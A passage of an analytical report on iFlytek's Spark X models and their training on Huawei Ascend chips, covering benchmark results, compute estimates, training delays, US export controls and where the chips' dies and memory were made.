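| IFEval (following instructions) | 93.0 | 89.8† | 91.5† | 45.3 | 94.8 |

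X2.5-4B beats Qwen3.5-4B on 19 of the 21 tests and the much larger Qwen3.5-9B on 14. It is strongest in mathematics and agent tasks and weaker on science knowledge, where larger models usually do better. It scores slightly below Qwen3.5-4B on handling long documents, the feature iFlytek advertised most.

Two of the results look odd. SWE-Bench Pro is meant to be harder than SWE-Bench Verified, and every other model on the card with both scores does worse on Pro, but X2.5-4B does better. Its developers may have trained it on similar tasks or used different setups for the two tests. SparkLLM's own test gave Gemma4-E4B 45.3% on IFEval, far below the 78.6% that Alibaba reported for a Qwen model with only 2 billion parameters, which suggests a problem with the test run. Since the weights are public, anyone can repeat these tests.

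The card also gives enough information to estimate the computing power for pre-training:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × 4 billion × 20 trillion = 4.8 × 10²³

Assuming an MFU of 40%, 1,000 910B chips, each with a peak of 313 trillion operations a second, would need about 44 days to pre-train one model and another 19 to pre-train the 1.7B model. A ten-thousand-chip cluster like Feixing No. 1 could in principle pre-train both within a week. The claim that they were trained on Ascend chips is therefore plausible, but a modest Nvidia cluster could also have trained them.

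The weights don't show which it was. Researchers can use them to check the architecture, count the parameters and test the answers, and because SparkLLM also posted the base versions, they can see how much the models learned before post-training. But there is no accepted way to tell from weights what make of chip computed them, or how many tokens and failed attempts went into the training. The card's instructions for running the models on Ascend don't help either, since the card also has instructions for Nvidia chips. Training logs, with copies of the model saved during training, would be better evidence, and an independent audit of the cluster would be better still.

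### A year against three months

At the launch of X2.6, Liu Qingfeng was unusually frank about how much using Chinese chips had slowed iFlytek's training. He said that iFlytek had often needed a year to train a major version of a model when others needed three months, but that training was now four times as fast. Jiemian's *要“用得起”也要“用得好”，科大讯飞为行业重算AI“成本账”* (2026), an admiring article on a business news site, reports these remarks, and 华龙网 gives a similar account.

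A job that takes a year instead of three months runs at 25% of the speed. At the nearly 80% that Liu had claimed in April 2025, it would take less than four months.

The simplest way to reconcile the two is to assume Liu was talking about the past. His 25% matches the figure iFlytek has given for the end of 2024, before most of the tuning. This is an inference, because he didn't say which models had taken a year. It also doesn't explain why he contrasted that year with X2.6's fourfold gain, which came long after iFlytek had reported 84%.

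Long inputs may explain that. 澎湃新闻's *科大讯飞发布端云一体星火X2.6及系列产品，推动全国产AI迈向规模化应用* (2026) tied the fourfold gain specifically to training on very long contexts, and both it and Jiemian attributed the earlier slowness to the limited memory and bandwidth of Chinese chips. With ordinary attention, the model compares each token with all earlier ones, so a million-token input, 100 times as long as a 10,000-token one, needs about 10,000 times as many comparisons. The intermediate results for such a long input don't fit on one chip, so engineers split the input across many chips, which then have to exchange data. Splitting short inputs the same way wastes time. iFlytek says its new method assigns chips according to the length of each task.

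If that account is right, efficiency on Huawei chips rose for one kind of training and fell again when iFlytek took on a harder kind. The sources confirm that long inputs slowed training but don't show how much of the year this accounts for.

A shortage of chips may also have contributed. iFlytek's relative efficiency figure compares clusters of equal size, so it leaves out any advantage rivals had in the number of chips. If iFlytek pre-trained its 293-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens, like the small models, and reached Huawei's 30% MFU, the run would take about 44 days on 10,000 chips but more than seven months on 2,000. iFlytek has disclosed neither the number of tokens nor the number of chips, so this explanation is only a guess.

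Breakdowns are another possibility, since an efficiency figure measured while a cluster is running excludes the days when it is idle. Jiemian listed recovery from failures among the engineering problems iFlytek had to solve, but did not say how much time iFlytek lost to them.

Repeated runs have slightly better support. Jiemian quoted Liu as saying that X2.6 took two or three training runs to solve the basic problems. Three full runs at 80% efficiency would take about 11 months, close to the year he described. But 吕 reported that training X2.6 took two to three *months*, so one of the two outlets may have misheard the same remark.

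The fourfold gain would bring a year down to three months only if it applied to the whole of training. If long inputs took up half of the year, speeding them up fourfold would leave:

6 months + 6 months ÷ 4 = 7.5 months

Two to three months for X2.6 would be faster than that, but X2.6 may not have been trained from scratch. SparkLLM says the small X2.6 has the same architecture as its predecessor and improved through better post-training, and the large one is also the same size as its predecessor.

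The hardware may have changed too. In April 2026 iFlytek told investors that it planned to release a flagship model in October on the Ascend 950, a newer Huawei chip. As 吕 pointed out, iFlytek did not name the chip it had used when it released X2.6. The company credits its gains to software, but outsiders can't tell how much a faster chip helped without knowing which one it used.

iFlytek's research costs rose by about 21% in the first nine months of 2026, to 3.85 billion yuan, and it lost 763 million yuan before one-off items, 吕 reported. The company does not say how much of its research spending went on adapting its models to Chinese chips.

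iFlytek no longer does all of that work on Huawei's chips. Jiemian reported that the company had also adapted its training software to chips from two other Chinese designers, Cambricon's MLU590 and Hygon's BW1000, and improved the software's efficiency on both. Jiemian gave no figures for either chip and did not say that iFlytek had trained a complete Spark model on them.

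## What Spark X1 shows about export controls

### The H20 restriction

The week before iFlytek announced its April 2025 upgrade of X1, the US government restricted exports to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to meet the October 2023 limits. Nvidia told investors it would take a $5.5 billion charge for lost sales (Kahn, 2025, *Trump's restrictions on Nvidia's China sales may not be enough*). On 22 April, Liu Qingfeng told iFlytek's investors that US restrictions would probably get worse. He said the company's Chinese computing platform would be a safeguard if China lost Nvidia's chips altogether, according to tech360.tv's *iFlytek Showcases AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips* (2025).

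*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that the H20 is much slower at arithmetic than the banned H100 but has more memory, which suits it to inference and reinforcement learning. The restriction therefore affected the stage of training that turns a general model into one like X1.

X1 changed little for iFlytek. According to Jiang's *iFlytek says using local chips in AI models extends development time*, Liu said his company was probably the only Chinese model developer that insisted on domestic chips, and that it did so to avoid the risk of losing imported ones. But iFlytek was on the Entity List, so it had already lost most of its access to them. X1 was more informative for larger Chinese firms that still bought from Nvidia, because they could now see roughly what switching to domestic chips would require.

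By September, Washington had indicated that it would license H20 sales after all. Meanwhile, Beijing was asking Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent why they wanted American processors, according to *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*. Either government could now cut off a Chinese buyer's access to Nvidia chips.

### A substitute, at a price

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued in April 2026 that a shortage of computing power was making Chinese researchers better at designing algorithms. He said it would be a "horrible outcome" for the United States if a DeepSeek model came out on Huawei's chips first (Gordon, 2026, *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*). Huang had a commercial interest in selling chips, but *Huawei Connect 2025*, by the market research company Forrester, also credits the controls with pushing Huawei to develop its own chips, networking and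 software.

iFlytek's history is better evidence for this view than either statement. Caixin Global (2025) dates the company's full commitment to Chinese chips to October 2022, when the US tightened its restrictions on iFlytek. The Huawei cluster and Spark V3.5 followed within 16 months, and it is hard to see why iFlytek would have paid for all that work if it could simply have bought Nvidia's chips.

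CSET and SemiAnalysis emphasize how the controls held China back. CSET found that after Huawei lost access to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC in 2020, it needed at least two years to redesign its processor and have it made in China, for a gain of only 18%. Huawei also made too few chips. It reportedly produced 200,000 910Bs in 2024, when about a million Nvidia processors reached China legally, according to the research group Epoch AI. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis argued that without the controls, China would already have had enough computing power for DeepSeek's V4 by September 2025. Nobody can test that, but V4 did not appear until April 2026.

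Patel and colleagues reply to Huang that China wanted its own chips long before the controls, so selling it more Nvidia hardware would not have changed its plans. This explains why Huawei designs chips, but not why a software company would train on them. Most Chinese developers kept using Nvidia while they could still buy its weaker chips freely, while iFlytek, which could not, switched to Huawei early. This suggests that the controls did create customers for Huawei, and also that Huawei's chips were worse, since few companies chose them when they could buy Nvidia's.

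Training on Huawei chips has become more efficient with practice, as iFlytek's figures illustrate. Cunningham (2026) concluded in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that controls still slow Chinese developers and raise their costs, but increasingly affect how they design models and clusters rather than whether they can build them.

Those figures compare the 910B only with the A800, an old Nvidia chip. iFlytek's engineers closed most of that gap, but Nvidia's newer chips are much faster. Cunningham estimates that the GB300 delivers eight to ten times the training throughput of an Ascend 910C. The 910C combines two 910B processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing), so one GB300 would do the work of very roughly 16 to 20 of the chips that trained X1.

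### Who made the 910B

On the April 2025 call, iFlytek said it had trained X1 entirely with Huawei chips "produced domestically", in Trivium China's words. CSET also believed that a Chinese foundry, SMIC, made Huawei's 910B. But the analysis firm TechInsights took one apart and found a die from TSMC, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* reported. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a closely matching die. Sophgo denied any link to Huawei.

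US government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them. Huawei used shell companies to place the orders, and the shipments violated US export controls, according to CSIS, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Patel and colleagues put the number of dies at over 2.9 million.

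SMIC's share is less certain. Patel and colleagues forecast that in 2025 it would make enough dies for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, more than Huawei could find memory for. They also estimated how many finished chips Huawei shipped from both foundries' dies: 507,000 in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. At one die per 910B and two per 910C, the 2025 chips needed:

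653,000 × 2 + 152,000 = 1.46 million dies

The 2024 chips needed another 0.5 to 0.8 million dies. The total for both years is at most about 2.2 million, so TSMC's dies alone could have covered every Ascend chip Huawei shipped, even with some losses in assembly.

iFlytek's first chips may be an exception. Its Feixing No. 1 cluster opened in October 2023, and 3DTested reports estimates that place the TSMC purchases in 2024. SMIC's large-scale production began only in the third quarter of that year, but ten thousand chips is not many. A wafer holds about 130 dies of this size by CSET's estimate, so even if only one die in five worked, SMIC would have needed fewer than 400 wafers. The original cluster could well contain Chinese-made dies, while any chips that iFlytek added during 2024 are more likely to contain Taiwanese ones. iFlytek has not published the chips' origins.

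The memory is a clearer case. In the chips that trained X1, it almost certainly came from abroad, most likely from South Korea. Most versions of the 910B carry four stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Patel and colleagues estimated that China had obtained 13 million foreign stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Samsung shipped 7 million in the month between Washington's announcement of HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and the deadline for compliance. China's main memory maker, CXMT, had shipped very little HBM by September 2025. Huawei scheduled its first chip with its own HBM, the Ascend 950PR, for early 2026, according to *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a speech by its then rotating chairman, Xu (2025). Notebookcheck reported that a teardown of the 910C found Samsung and SK Hynix memory next to TSMC dies.

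Even a die from SMIC depends on imported machines. Patel and colleagues note that some SMIC plants may still buy lithography scanners from the Dutch company ASML that can make chips of this class.

So iFlytek may well have trained X1 without Nvidia chips, but it very probably relied on foreign manufacturing. A model trained on smuggled Taiwanese dies is evidence of weak enforcement, but it shows little about what Chinese companies could do if enforcement worked.

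### The model beneath X1

"Trained entirely" also has to cover the model that iFlytek started from. A developer could take a general model pre-trained on Nvidia chips, put it through reinforcement learning on Huawei chips and truthfully say that the reasoning training ran entirely on Chinese chips, even though pre-training, the most expensive stage, ran on American ones.

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) illustrates how much smaller the later stage can be. It describes further training of DeepSeek's V4-Flash on 128 Ascend 910Cs, in 800 steps of 128 examples, each up to 8,192 tokens long:

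800 × 128 × 8,192 ≈ 0.84 billion tokens

iFlytek's subsidiary reported about 20 trillion tokens for pre-training its small open models, over 20,000 times as many. A much larger job, on V4-Pro, used at least 1,000 910Cs, as Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* reported. That too was post-training, so neither project reveals which chips DeepSeek used to pre-train V4.

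iFlytek does not appear to have named the model beneath X1. By its own account it was already training its Spark models on the Huawei platform when work on X1 began, so a base model from the same platform is the natural assumption. But X1 is much smaller than Spark V3.5, and iFlytek's claim about V3.5 does not automatically extend to a model of a different size.

Feixing No. 1 was large enough to train X1. Pre-training a dense model with 70 billion parameters on, say, 10 trillion tokens takes 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 39 days on ten thousand 910Bs at 40% of their peak speed. iFlytek's claim that it did all of X1's training on Ascend chips is therefore credible, though the company is the only source for it.

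### DeepSeek, Meituan and China Telecom

DeepSeek reportedly had more trouble with Huawei's chips than iFlytek admitted to. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that using the chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model and that the company could not get acceptable performance from them. DeepSeek is not known to have confirmed this. When DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, Gordon reported that the company said it had used Huawei's Ascend processors for training. According to Cunningham, DeepSeek said only that it had optimized V4 for Ascend, and Huawei did not specify which stage of training its chips were used for. In a leaked talk with investors, DeepSeek's founder mentioned an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham calculated that these would be enough to serve users and do much of the post-training, but found no proof that they were used to pre-train V4.

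Shen (2026) wrote in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (South China Morning Post, 17 June) that none of China's top models were known to have been pre-trained on Chinese chips. This does not contradict iFlytek's claim to have trained Spark on Huawei chips, because Spark was not usually counted among the top models. X1 had come close to DeepSeek's R1 on mathematics, but by mid-2026 R1 was well behind the best models. Shen also referred only to what was known, and no outsider had confirmed iFlytek's claim.

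LongCat-2.0, a model from the food delivery company Meituan, has since weakened that statement a little. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active, and Meituan says it trained the model on more than 50,000 Chinese processors without having to go back to an earlier saved version. Meituan did not name the chip, but said it had less memory than Nvidia's 80 GB H800. Cunningham inferred that the chip was probably the 910B or something similar, and estimated that the run took about 33 days.

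LongCat's training run was smaller than the size of the cluster suggests. Training on 35 trillion tokens took about 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly less than Huawei's dense Pangu Ultra took a year earlier. Outside tests place LongCat near Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, below the leading models. If Meituan's account is accurate, LongCat is good evidence that a run of this size is possible on Chinese chips, but not that such a run produces a top model.

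State-owned China Telecom has published the most detail. On 4 December 2026 it launched Xing4.1-Preview, a mixture of experts with 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), by the company's Xingchen AGI Lab, describes pre-training a model of this size on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs with Huawei's MindSpore framework. The 910C multiplies matrices well but is weaker at vector operations and at moving data from memory, and each extra layer adds more of both. The lab therefore chose 45 wide layers over 60 narrower ones, which raised training throughput by about 10%. Spreading the model over the chips without dividing it into successive stages added 16.1%.

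Chi and Xu (2026) report in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* that the company also livestreamed its training system for three days in late November, showing the status of more than 8,000 cards. iFlytek has offered nothing comparable for X1, though a livestream shows only that chips are busy, not what they are computing.

*中国电信Xing4.1-Preview* (谭, 2026) described the chip, framework and training as all domestic. The teardown of a 910C is a reason to doubt that the chip is domestic, unless China Telecom's cards are new enough to contain SMIC dies and Chinese memory.

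Chi and Xu report that ByteDance has pre-trained its open Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips too. Shen's statement is now harder to defend for large models in general but still seems to hold for the strongest ones. Cunningham found in mid-2026 that DeepSeek and Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, appeared to reserve Nvidia hardware for their most important training runs.

### US rules and the shortage of chips in 2026

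On 13 May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D chips without authorization could break US export rules, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology without the necessary licences. The warning covered the chip that iFlytek says it used to train X1. Because iFlytek was already on the Entity List, the warning mattered less to it than to a company that still had American suppliers to lose. That month the Bureau also said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration.

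Chinese companies could still use Nvidia's best chips by renting them abroad. ByteDance trained its Seed models in an American cloud, according to Patel and colleagues. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million points of total processing performance to companies based in China. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Feixing No. 1, with ten thousand 910Bs, would score about 50 million. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop serving them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

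The rule also makes it harder for foundries to treat an advanced chip from an unapproved designer as exempt from the controls, which should help close the route through which Huawei got TSMC's dies. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Congress was considering stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill in early December, according to *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026) in The Washington Sun.

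The rental rule is likely to send more Chinese developers to Huawei, as the Entity List did with iFlytek, but Huawei may not have enough chips for them. In December, Yan Junjie, the founder of the Chinese lab MiniMax, rated its new M4 model 50 out of 100 and blamed limited computing power, Chi and Xu reported. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas Nvidia chips, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

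A single finished model is weak evidence about this shortage. Cunningham estimated that 50,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DTs could pre-train a model the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in about 49 days, compared with about five days for the same number of GB300s. But the final run may use only a fifth or less of the computing a new model requires, because developers first test designs and data on smaller models. A lab would therefore need a cluster of that size for much of a year.
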